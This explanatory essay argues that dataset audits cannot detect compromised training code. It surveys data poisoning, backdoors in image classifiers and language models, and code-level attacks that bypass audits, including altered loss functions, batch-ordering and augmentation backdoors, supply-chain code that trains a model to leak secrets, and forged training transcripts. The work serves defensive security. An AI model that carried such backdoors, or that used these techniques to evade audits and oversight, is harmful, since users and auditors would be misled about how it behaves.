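# Why dataset auditing cannot detect training-pipeline compromise

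## How models are trained and what a dataset audit checks

A dataset audit examines the stored data used to train a machine-learning model. The auditor determines where the files came from (their provenance), whether their labels are correct, and how many an attacker may have altered. Organisations commission these audits because training data shapes much of a model's behaviour, and because researchers have repeatedly shown that tampering with the data can make a model misbehave.

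But a model depends on more than its data. Software reads the files, measures the model's errors and adjusts the model in response. The training pipeline consists of this software, its libraries, settings, random numbers and starting values, the machines it runs on, and the people with access to those machines. A dataset auditor assumes that the pipeline uses the data as documented. Whether that assumption is justified depends more on computer security than on data quality, and judging it requires some idea of how training works.

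### The training loop

A small image classifier might be trained on 50,000 colour photographs, 5,000 for each of ten categories such as airplane, cat and ship, with each photograph labelled by category. (CIFAR-10, a public dataset on which researchers have tested many attacks and defences, has these proportions.) The classifier is a neural network, which amounts to a long formula with a few hundred thousand adjustable numbers, called weights, that start at random values. Given a photograph, the network outputs ten probabilities, one per category.

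Training repeats four steps. The code draws a batch, say 128 photographs with their labels. It runs the photographs through the network to get the outputs. It then computes the loss, a single number for how wrong those outputs are. A common choice is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label: a network that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1 on that photograph, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs a loss of about 4.6. Last, the code updates the weights. It works out the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

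*w* ← *w* − *η* ∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for the step size. One pass through the 50,000 photographs takes 391 updates, and a full run may take a hundred passes. Training a language model follows the same loop, with text instead of photographs and the next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of the label.

The dataset enters this loop only when the code draws the batch. The weights change only through the gradient, which depends on what the code loaded and what it computed as the loss.

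### Backdoors and the people who can plant them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses one of the simplest kinds. The experimenters put a white square, three pixels by three, in the bottom-right corner of some training images and changed those images' labels to class 0. If class 0 is airplane, a network trained on the altered set learns to recognise airplanes and also learns to associate the square with the airplane label. It then classifies an ordinary image of a cat correctly, but classifies the same image as an airplane when the square is added.

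A backdoored model's clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that it classifies correctly, and its attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that it gives the attacker's chosen label. Someone who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which may look normal.

Data poisoning is planting a backdoor or a fault by changing or adding training data. The poison rate is the fraction of training examples that the attacker has changed or added. If an attacker stamps the square on 250 photographs from the other nine categories and relabels them as airplanes, the poison rate is 250 in 50,000, or 0.5%, and the airplane category grows to 5,250 images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this dirty-label poisoning because the labels are false. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker keeps a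 plausible label and alters the image itself so that the network's internal representation of it shifts towards the attacker's target.

A code-level attacker is someone who can change the training code or the environment it runs in, without needing to touch the dataset. For example, they could alter the lines that compute the loss.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps these routes apart in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. There Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list six capabilities relevant to attacks on predictive systems, the class to which image classifiers belong:

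| Capability | What it means |
|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies training samples |
| Model control | The attacker changes the model's weights, for example by inserting a trojan |
| Testing data control | The attacker alters the inputs that the finished model receives |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker cannot choose the labels of poisoned samples |
| Source code control | The attacker modifies the learning algorithm's code, including its random number generator or third-party libraries |
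| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees the predictions |

To mount a backdoor attack through data, an attacker needs some control over both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the test data, to present it later. Vassilev and colleagues add that control of the source code is also enough, particularly when a developer outsources training to a party with more computing power. They leave attacks on the underlying platforms to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, so an auditor who uses only their taxonomy will have an incomplete list of ways to attack the pipeline.

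### The audit, step by step

An audit of the 50,000 photographs would normally start with records of who collected the images, where they came from, and what anyone did to them afterwards. To check that the files are the ones the records describe, the auditor computes a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint, designed so that changing a single pixel produces a completely different value and so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same value. If every hash matches the supplier's signed list, nobody has altered the files since the supplier made the list. The check can't detect earlier tampering, so if the attacker stamped the 250 photographs before the list was made, all 50,000 hashes would still match.

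The auditor then checks the labels, either by having reviewers look at a random sample or by training a second model on part of the data and examining the images where its predictions disagree with the stored labels. Both checks can catch dirty-label poison, such as a cat labeled as an airplane, because the label is wrong. However, the random sample has to be large. A sample of 500 photographs would contain two or three of the 250 poisoned ones on average, and would miss all of them about 8% of the time. Reviewers may also mistake two or three errors in 500 for ordinary carelessness, unless they notice the small white square. Checking labels doesn't reveal clean-label poison, because those labels are correct.

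The last part of the audit is a statistical search for poisoned examples. Its two classic methods, both from 2018, assume that a network trained on poisoned data internally processes those examples differently from clean ones, even when it gives both the same label.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) looks for a direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the numbers that one of its later layers produces for each image. For each category, the defender subtracts the average and finds the direction along which the results vary most (the top singular vector). An image's outlier score is the square of its extent along that direction. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and retrains from scratch. The method fails on raw pixels because ordinary photographs vary too much,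 but since the trigger predicts the label so well, the trained network amplifies it. The supporting theorem guarantees separation if the squared distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned groups is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² bounds the spread within each group and *ε* is the poisoned fraction of the category. The required squared distance is 120*σ*² at 5% poison and 600*σ*² at 1%, so the guarantee is harder to meet when the attacker poisons fewer images.

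Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, sorts the examples into groups instead of ranking them. The defender again trains a network on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activity for each example, groups the records by label and reduces them to a few dimensions. The k-means algorithm then splits each label's records into two clusters. It does this even when there is no poison, so the defender has to judge the split. Clean categories tended to divide roughly in half, while in poisoned ones the poison fell in a separate cluster from the legitimate data over 99% of the time. A lopsided split is therefore suspicious. The defender can also retrain without the suspect cluster and see how the new network classifies it. If the network classifies most of a cluster labeled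 "airplane" as cats, the images are probably mislabeled cats.

The auditor also uses cluster sizes to estimate how much of the data is poisoned. If the airplane category splits into clusters of 5,000 and 250 photographs, the estimate is 4.8% of the category and 0.5% of the dataset. The spectral signatures method cannot produce this estimate because it requires an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples as an input. It then deletes one and a half times that number from every category. With a bound of 250, it would remove 3,750 of the 50,000 photographs, at least 3,500 of them clean.

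Both papers also define what the attacker can do. Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who may know the network's design and the training algorithm but does not train the model. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter samples and labels but cannot manipulate the training process or the final model.

### How well the search works

These methods work well against the attacks they were designed to detect. Tran and colleagues found that 250 corrupted images in CIFAR-10 were enough to make a network misclassify more than 90% of triggered test images. After filtering and retraining, the misclassification rate fell to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues likewise rate spectral and activation filters as effective against many dirty-label attacks and attacks that use a visible patch. An audit that includes these filters makes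 crude poisoning considerably harder, and its label checks also catch accidental errors.

Subtler poison is harder to detect. When the trigger is a single pixel, clean and poisoned examples no longer separate well inside the network, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a harder test, in which the experimenters hid 100 poisoned images among 800 and used the spectral method to flag 135 suspects, having specified which category to search. For most of the category pairs they tried, the method found none of the poisoned images, whereas a random selection of 135 would have included about 17.

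Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested 28 configurations of the method on models that summarise program code, under nine attack scenarios. The configuration used in most earlier work was suboptimal in six of the nine. In one of those six, at a 5% poison rate, the backdoor still worked every time after cleaning with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time after cleaning with the best ones. No configuration was best in every scenario, and the right choice depended heavily on the poison rate. At 1%, examining ten or more directions of variation cut the average attack success rate to 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for fewer than ten. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better. To choose the right settings, an auditor would therefore need to know roughly the poison rate, which the audit is meant to determine.

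Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed correlated only weakly with whether the backdoor stopped working (0.31, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A low remaining poison rate is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Poison in web-scale data

A determined person could look through 50,000 photographs, but developers pretrain large language models on more text than anyone could read, much of it from the public web. For such data, the poison rate is a poor guide to the danger.

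Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%, which is an implausible amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. Each poisoned document contained normal text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that a backdoored model would produce gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250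 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

If an auditor certified that at most 0.01% of that model's training text was poisoned, the text could still contain about 15,000 documents of this kind, roughly sixty times the number that sufficed. Provenance records are also of limited help, because they would correctly name Wikipedia as the source of a page that an attacker had manipulated. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training corpus.

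The result has limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. The team did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also says poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it.

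Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, put the models through clean post-training as agents that operate a computer's command line, and checked whether a trigger would make the agents download and run an attacker's script. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The attack was much weaker at low doses. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 1.4%, from a single training run. The earlier figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple backdoor, measured before post-training,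 and a more useful backdoor may need many more. Even so, auditing is hardly easier, because the most effective poison was plain prose, such as a note describing a routine software fix, which gives a filter little to detect. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch almost every poisoned document.

All of these attacks put the unwanted behaviour in the data, where a patient enough reader could in principle find it. Indirect poisoning leaves it out of the data entirely. In *Winter Soldier*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) made language models give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither sequence appeared in the training corpus. Weights change only through the gradient, so training on a text that produces nearly the same gradient as the secret pair changes the weights in nearly the same way. The researchers computed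 the gradient that the secret pair would have produced and searched for other token sequences whose gradients pointed in the same direction. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough. The method had a benign purpose, which was to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained on the data. In the strongest test, the odds that a model not trained on the data would match the secret responses so well by chance were below 1 in 10⁵⁵.

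An auditor who searches the corpus for the target behaviour will not find it, but for now cruder checks can still catch the crafted texts. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, which covers models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Bouaziz and colleagues report that the texts read as gibberish and that an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every one as low quality. They had not tried to disguise the texts, and they expect that further work could make them stealthier.

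## Why a clean dataset says nothing about the training code

The crafted texts in *Winter Soldier* were in the corpus, where a crude quality filter could pick them out. But an attacker who changes the training code can give a model a backdoor without changing any of the stored data. No dataset audit, however thorough, can detect this, because nothing the auditor examines depends on the code.

### The argument

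Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for ways to let a developer prove which data went into a model, and to do so they wrote the training run as a function. Its inputs are the data in order, everything else that someone would need to repeat the run (the loss function, the random seeds, details of the software and hardware), and some hardware noise that nobody controls. Its output is the final weights. For an auditor it helps to split these inputs a little differently:

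*W* = *T*(*D*, *C*, *E*, *s*)

*W* stands for the weights, *D* for the stored dataset, *C* for the training code, *E* for the environment and *s* for the random numbers, hardware noise included. *T* is the act of running it all. A dataset audit is also a function, with fewer inputs:

*V* = *A*(*D*, *r*)

*V* is the verdict, either a pass or a flag, and *r* represents the auditor's random choices, such as which 500 photographs to inspect.

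Suppose two companies hold identical datasets. One runs the documented code, *C*₀, and the other runs *C*₁, which an attacker has altered. Their weights may differ. Their verdicts can differ only by the luck of the auditor's sampling, since the code does not appear in *A* at all:

Pr(flag | *D*, *C*₁) = Pr(flag | *D*, *C*₀)

When *D* is clean, the right-hand side is the audit's false-alarm rate, so the audit flags a compromised pipeline exactly as often as it falsely flags a clean one. If it raises false alarms 5% of the time, it flags 5% of code attacks, which is no better than flagging pipelines at random at the same rate. Stricter thresholds don't help, because an auditor who flags 20% of clean datasets will flag 20% of the compromised pipelines too. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who alters the environment or the random numbers.

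The statistical filters train a network of their own, so the audit also involves training code. If the auditor uses separate, trusted code, that code is part of *A* and is the same for both companies. If the auditor borrows the company's code, the malicious part may run during the audit, and the verdict could in principle depend on it. But spectral signatures and activation clustering both look for a group of stored examples that stands apart in how the network responds to it. No stored example carries the trigger, so the group they look for does not exist.

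The equation holds for a fixed dataset. Applying it across many companies requires assuming that companies with compromised code have datasets no dirtier than everyone else's. An attacker who changes both the code and the data makes that assumption false.

### What a pass does to the risk

Imagine a buyer who thinks, before any audit, that there is a 1% chance that someone poisoned a model's training data and a separate 1% chance that someone compromised its training code. The audit flags 90% of poisoned datasets and 5% of clean ones. (All four numbers are illustrative.)

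Out of 100,000 such models, 1,000 have poisoned data. The audit passes 100 of these and 94,050 of the 99,000 models with clean data. So 100 of the 94,150 models that pass, or about 0.11%, have poisoned data.

Compromised code affects 1,000 of the 100,000 models. If the two threats are independent, 10 of these also have poisoned data and 990 do not. The audit passes one of the 10 and about 940 of the 990. Roughly 941 of the 94,150 models that pass therefore have compromised code, or 1%, the same rate as before the audit.

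| Threat | Before the audit | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | 1% | 0.11% | 15.4% |
| Compromised code | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| At least one of them | 1.99% | 1.11% | 16.2% |

Passing a dataset audit is evidence about the data, but it cuts the buyer's total risk by less than half. Even a perfect dataset audit would leave a 1% risk from compromised code. After a pass, the code is compromised in about nine-tenths of the cases where something is still wrong, so a second, better dataset audit could remove very little of the remaining risk.

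Assuming a detection rate of 90% is also generous when there is little poison to find. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested two dataset filters, SPECTRE and TED, against images marked with a visible white square. With 2.5% or 5% of the training images poisoned, the filters found between 72% and 100% of the poison, depending on the dataset. At 0.5% they found almost none. Tran and colleagues succeeded against 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, which is also 0.5%. The results probably differ because the network in *(A)iSpy* had barely learned the trigger at that rate (the attack worked 0.9% of the time), and such filters depend on the network having learned it. A filter that finds no poison can flag a poisoned dataset only by false alarm. Its detection rate is therefore 5%, the rate at which it flags clean data, and a pass leaves the poisoning risk at 1% as well.

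### A backdoor from the loss computation

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) showed in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that altered code can turn clean data into a working backdoor. Their attacker changes only the code that computes the loss, for instance in an open-source library that the victim imports. They call the attack blind because the attacker cannot modify the training data, watch the code run or obtain the finished model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in the survey chapter *Deep Learning Backdoors*, class it as a black-box attack because the attacker needs no direct access to the training data or the training process. Most earlier attacks needed access to one or the other, and a company that trains in-house on private data gives an attacker neither.

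Ordinary loss code takes a batch of inputs *x* with labels *y*, runs the model and computes the loss for the main task, *ℓ*ₘ. The altered code does this too. It then makes copies of the inputs, adds the trigger to them, gives them the attacker's chosen labels, and runs the copies through the model to get a second loss, *ℓ*ᵦ, for the backdoor. What it hands back to the rest of the program is a mixture:

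*ℓ* = *α*₀*ℓ*ₘ + *α*₁*ℓ*ᵦ

The unmodified part of the pipeline computes the gradient of this loss and updates the weights as usual, so the network learns the main task and the backdoor together. The triggered copies exist in memory only during the training step, and the program never saves them.

Choosing the two coefficients is the hard part. If *α*₁ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, accuracy on the main task drops and someone may investigate. An attacker who controlled the training could try several values. The blind attacker never sees a result, so the code has to find the balance itself while it runs. It uses a known method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, which picks non-negative coefficients that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient

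*α*₀∇*ℓ*ₘ + *α*₁∇*ℓ*ᵦ

as short as possible. Unless that shortest combination is zero, a small enough step against it lowers both losses, so neither task improves at the other's expense. In an experiment with two backdoors in one digit-recognising model, this automatic balance gave 96.0% accuracy on the main task, compared with 94.5% for fixed, equal coefficients.

The main demonstration used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The trigger was a pattern of nine pixels, and the attacker's label was "hen". A network trained from scratch classified 65.3% of ordinary test images correctly both with and without the backdoor. With the backdoor, it labeled 99% of images containing the pattern as hens. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also fine-tuned a network that started at 69.1% accuracy. The backdoor lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points when the trigger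 was a single pixel and by 0.4 when it was a toy placed in the scene. Both attacks succeeded 99% of the time.

An auditor could confirm every stored label and learn nothing about two of their other backdoors. One model learned to count the faces in a photograph, from labels that gave only the count. When one pixel was switched off, it instead reported which of four particular people was present, with 62% accuracy. Another model judged whether film reviews were positive, but it called a review positive whenever the text mentioned Ed Wood, a director known for terrible films. Anyone who wrote his name would set off the backdoor without meaning to.

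The most direct comparison between poisoning the data and altering the code comes from tests of a defence called differentially private training. It clips each gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise, so that a small group of unusual examples cannot influence the model much. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose settings strong enough to stop a backdoor planted by poisoning 1% of the ImageNet training data. Under the same settings, their code attack still succeeded 99% of the time, with accuracy on the main task unchanged at about 66%. The defence relies on poisoned examples being rare, but altered loss code can add the backdoor to every batch, so that it affects every gradient.

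A company that doubts its own audit might accept that the auditor missed some poison and add a training method that weakens the effect of any that remains. That is sensible against poisoning, but it protects against a code attack no better than the audit does, although the attack's designers concede that a version altering only some batches would be more exposed to the defence. The company may not use such a defence anyway, since people who train on data they trust have little reason to. Training a second model on the same clean data and comparing the two would not help either, unless the second run used different code, because the altered code would put the backdoor in both models.

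These models were small by current standards, but later work has applied the idea to language models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, tampered with the model code that a company downloads along with a model's weights. As the company fine-tuned the model on its own private text, the code created extra training examples in memory that taught the model to reveal passwords and similar secrets on request. Although the company chose all the data and wrote the training scripts, the attack recovered exact copies of over 98% of the targeted secrets in the default setting.

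Control of the code may also permit kinds of backdoor that false labels cannot plant. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, lists the routes by which a trigger rule can reach a model, including the labels of poisoned examples, inputs optimised for the purpose, the random numbers used in training, and direct changes to the weights. Kaneko proves a limit on backdoors that enter through the labels alone. Training a model on labelled examples until it recognises the trigger is itself a way of learning the trigger rule, so a defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by repeating the procedure. False labels therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn. The known backdoors that hide their trigger rule cryptographically use the random numbers or the weights, and a code-level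 attacker can reach both.

The theorem gives little help to an auditor checking a model before release, who rarely has any triggered inputs to learn from. It concerns reconstructing a trigger, which is a different task from detecting that a model has one. It also does not imply that every code attack is hard to reverse, since the nine-pixel pattern is a simple rule however an attacker inserts it.

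### The stored dataset and the training stream

An auditor examines the stored dataset, but the model learns from the training stream, which is the ordered sequence of inputs and labels used for each update. In the blind attack, the stream contains triggered images that are not in the stored dataset.

Even in an honest run, training code shuffles the examples, and image pipelines usually crop, flip or recolour each photograph at random, so the network may never see a stored file exactly as it is on disk. The order of the examples can also matter. In some smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues found that when they packed poisoned examples more densely into batches, the model had to see more of them before it learned the backdoor. They suspect that learning depends on the number of successive updates that include some poison. If so, the same files can be more or less dangerous depending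 on how the loader arranges them, and a dataset audit does not examine that arrangement.

The poison rate is measured on the stored dataset. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models of tabular data, treats code poisoning as a separate attack in which the pipeline or loader applies the trigger. In a pure code attack, the poison rate is zero no matter how much poisoned data the model trains on.

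Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's film-review experiment shows how much the examples a model learns from can differ from the stored dataset. The extra computation in their basic attack slows training, which an engineer might notice, so they also built a limited variant that alters only 10% of the batches. In each altered batch, the code replaces half of the reviews with triggered versions: it overwrites part of a real review with the director's name and sets the label to "positive". The training set had 10,000 reviews, so one pass through it (an epoch) takes 313 batches of up to 32 reviews. About 31 of these batches are altered, with 16 replaced reviews in each, so the model learns from about 500 false examples per epoch. Across several configurations, main-task accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack and from 90.4% to 91.2% with it.

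An auditor of this dataset would hash 10,000 files and find 10,000 matches. The labels would be right, apart from ordinary mistakes, and there would be no planted examples for the filters to find. The auditor could truthfully report a poison rate of zero, even though poison made up 5% of the model's training stream and replaced about 500 genuine reviews in each epoch. A reader of that report might wrongly suppose that the model had learned from clean text.

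Stronger cryptography does not solve this problem. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) proposes combining the hashes of every sample and label into a single value, called a Merkle root, that changes if anyone alters even one label. The trainer checks the root before loading any data and stops if it does not match. This is a good way to catch edits made after the dataset's owner has signed it. In the film-review attack, however, the root would match, because the substitution happens after the check and changes no files. The check is also part of the training code, so an attacker with access to that code might be able to alter the check too.

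### Where the argument gives way

The argument fails if the attack leaves a trace in something the auditor examines. This can happen in a few ways, some of which are worth planning for.

Many pipelines do slow preparation steps, such as resizing images or splitting text into tokens, only once and save the result to disk for later epochs. If the malicious code is in one of those steps, the saved copy will contain the altered examples. An auditor could find them with the same methods that find other poisoned data, but would have to know that the saved copy exists and examine it after the pipeline has written it. An auditor who checked only the original files would miss them. Neither check would catch malicious code that acts during the loss computation and writes nothing to disk.

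An attacker may also combine tampered code with a little poisoned data. If half of all code-level attackers also poison the dataset, and the priors and error rates are as before, then 500 of the 1,000 models with compromised code have poisoned data. The audit passes 50 of these and 475 of the other 500. Those 525 are among 94,150 passes in total, so a pass lowers the risk of compromised code from 1% to 0.56%. A clean dataset is then some indirect evidence that the code is clean, because the two kinds of tampering tend to occur together.

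The value of a clean audit depends on how reliably the audit finds poison, and an attack that also compromises the training software can succeed with very little. Rahaman and colleagues built a malicious add-on for a machine-learning runtime, the software that executes the network's computations. An accomplice contributes a single training image with a visible trigger, a false label and a faint noise pattern that the add-on can recognise. When the image appears in a batch, the add-on subtracts the noise so that the network will learn the trigger instead. It then inserts the image again into each of the next 200 batches and multiplies the gradient there by five. On CIFAR-10, one such image produced a backdoor that worked 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the same trigger without the add-on.

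Neither dataset filter found the single image. A reviewer who saw it might well notice the square and the wrong label, but a random sample of 500 photographs out of 50,000 has only a 1% chance of including it. With detection this unlikely, the 0.56% in the example rises back to almost 1%. The exception is valid in principle and probably helps against clumsier attackers, but an auditor who claims this benefit should say which combined attacks the audit would have caught.

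The most promising exception is to audit the stream itself. If the auditor records the tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold a batch) as they reach the loss, the record will include the 500 false reviews, and the auditor can search it for poison in the usual way. But whether this works depends on who writes the record and from where in the program.

A list of the records a loader should have served is easy to produce but proves little about what the model was trained on. *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, a page in the documentation for the MaxText training library, describes a loader whose record at each step is a pure function of the random seed, the portion of the data and the step number. Anyone with those inputs can therefore recompute the intended sequence afterwards. But the calculation uses nothing else, so it gives the same result even if something replaced half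 of a batch before the loss was computed.

A recorder inside the running program is better, if it sits in the right place. In the Transformers library, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov modified for the film-review experiment, each model computes its loss inside the same function that receives the batch. A recorder at the entrance to that function would log 32 genuine reviews before the code created the false ones. A recorder deeper inside would log the false ones too, unless the attacker altered it. Malicious code running in the same process may be able to change what the recorder writes. Even an accurate record of the inputs and labels would show only part of Rahaman and colleagues' attack. It would include the repeated images but not the change to the gradient, which the add-on multiplies after the loss computation.

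The number of images also makes the stream hard to audit. The ImageNet run made 90 passes over 1.28 million photographs, so the stream contained about 115 million images. Storing a hash of each would take little space, but random cropping changes the hash, so the auditor would have to reproduce every crop to match the stream against the stored files.

When the developer supplies the record, the auditor has to consider that the developer may be lying. Choi and colleagues have the developer hand over a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved during training. They assume a dishonest developer could falsify it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which deals with verifying rules on large training runs, adds that a developer may be able to construct a false transcript that leads to exactly the same final weights. Tests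 for such forgeries exist, but they have to use far less compute than the original training, so Choi and colleagues accept that their tests will almost certainly miss a transcript that differs from the truth in only a few data points.

An honest developer with compromised code hands over the transcript without knowing that it is wrong. To trust a record of the training stream, an auditor needs evidence about the software that wrote it and the machine that software ran on. With that evidence, the auditor can draw some conclusions about the code, because the audit now covers more than the dataset.

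### Clean code and poisoned data

The argument also works with the roles reversed. A code audit depends on *C*, and perhaps on *E*, but not on *D*. Two companies that run identical code will get the same verdict even if one trains on poisoned data.

Dahme gives a small example in which the attacker relabels 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the dataset, to compromise a model that classifies vehicles from recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. The resulting model classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, the same as for a model trained on the correct labels. The 0.5% figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, since there were only about 182 trucks to train on and the attacker had relabelled a quarter of them. Trucks are also so rare in the data that misclassifying nearly all of them barely affects overall accuracy.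 The training code worked correctly, so reading every line of it would not have revealed the 48 changed labels, but a dataset audit could have. Dahme notes that hashing the label file would expose the change, as long as someone had recorded the hash before the attack.

The same holds for language models. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data in which some harmful requests carried a trigger and came with compliant answers. The model learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. As in their pretraining experiments, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw and much less on their share of the data. The fine-tuning code was ordinary, so a reviewer would have been right to approve it.

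A company that dropped its dataset audits to pay for code audits would therefore check for compromised code but no longer for poisoned data. If a code audit had the same error rates as the dataset audit in the example, a pass would cut the code risk to 0.11% and leave the poisoning risk at 1%.

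## Finding every point where training can depart from the dataset

A model can learn something that is not in its dataset through altered loss code or in at least half a dozen other ways. An auditor vouching for a model needs a list of these before deciding what to check. One practical way to make the list is to follow a single example, such as a cat photograph in CIFAR-10, from the disk to the finished weights and note everything that can change what the network learns from it.

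Each entry in the inventory should name the component, its supplier and a record, other than the dataset, that would look different if someone had tampered with the component. If the developer kept no such record, the entry should say that the auditor cannot tell whether anyone did.

### Batch order

The photograph first reaches the loader, which puts it in a batch with 127 others and determines when in the run the network trains on that batch. Developers shuffle the data so that no particular order has much influence. But an attacker who controls the order can use it to plant a backdoor without altering any image or label, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*.

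The attacker computes the gradient of a batch of triggered, mislabelled images but never trains the network on that batch. Instead, the attacker tries many batches of ordinary photographs and supplies the one whose gradient is closest to that of the triggered batch. There are more than 10³⁸⁵ ways to draw 128 photographs from 50,000, so the attacker has many batches to choose from, though only a tiny fraction can be tried. The crafted texts in *Winter Soldier* also relied on gradient matching, but here every example is genuine.

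With access to the model, the attack produced the chosen label on 91% of triggered images on average, compared with 99% when the attacker could alter the data. Without access to the model, the attacker had to estimate the gradients on a substitute network, and success fell to 68%. Results varied widely (±13 and ±19 points), so the method is less dependable than using false labels.

A dataset auditor would see 50,000 untouched files. Recording the training stream and searching it for poison would not help either, since the stream would contain only real photographs with correct labels. Only their order would be wrong, and the auditor could not detect that without knowing what the order should have been.

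### Augmentation

Image pipelines apply random flips, rotations and colour changes, known as augmentation, to help the network recognise a cat at any angle. Developers often take the augmentation code from open-source libraries without reading it. This code commonly wraps the dataset object, so it can access the labels as well as the images.

Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, built three attacks into augmentation code. The simplest uses an ordinary transformation as the trigger. The code rotates some photographs by 45° and changes their labels to class 0. On CIFAR-10, the trained network put every rotated test image in class 0, while its accuracy on ordinary images was 94.66%, slightly above the 94.43% of a network trained without the attack.

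The stored files would pass an audit, but the augmented batches would contain rotated cats labeled as airplanes. Anyone who read the code would see why. Label checks are less useful for augmentations that legitimately change labels, such as CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another and adjusts the label to match. A backdoor that used CutMix as its trigger worked more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10.

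Another version hides the backdoor in a generator, a second neural network that makes new training images from existing ones. The labels stay unchanged, and reading the code would not reveal the backdoor because the malicious behaviour is in the generator's weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, however, the variant with the most reliable trigger (99.65%) cut accuracy on ordinary images from 99.25% to 83.30%, a drop most developers would investigate. The inventory should still list any network that prepares training data as a model with its own weights and history.

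The subtlest attack uses AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed versions of a picture. Rance and colleagues replaced the random blending values with values computed to make the batch's gradient resemble that of a backdoored batch. This works like the batch-order attack but gives finer control, because the code can adjust blending values smoothly instead of trying one batch after another. After ten epochs of clean training, ten manipulated batches of 128 images were enough to create a backdoor that worked 95.77% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4.73 percentage points.

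Every image in those ten batches had its correct label and was one that the genuine AugMix could have produced. An auditor could inspect both the stored files and the augmented images and find nothing wrong. The attack's extra computation does take a noticeable amount of time, though, and a careful reader could find it in the source code.

### Random numbers

The ordering and AugMix attacks both replace a random choice with a deliberate one. An auditor can look for this because the random numbers used in training usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone with the seed and the procedure can recompute the whole sequence.

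If the developer declares the seed and logs the batch's examples and the augmentation settings applied at every step, the auditor can recompute both and look for the first step where they differ from the log. As with a recording of the training stream, the log is better evidence if separate software writes it.

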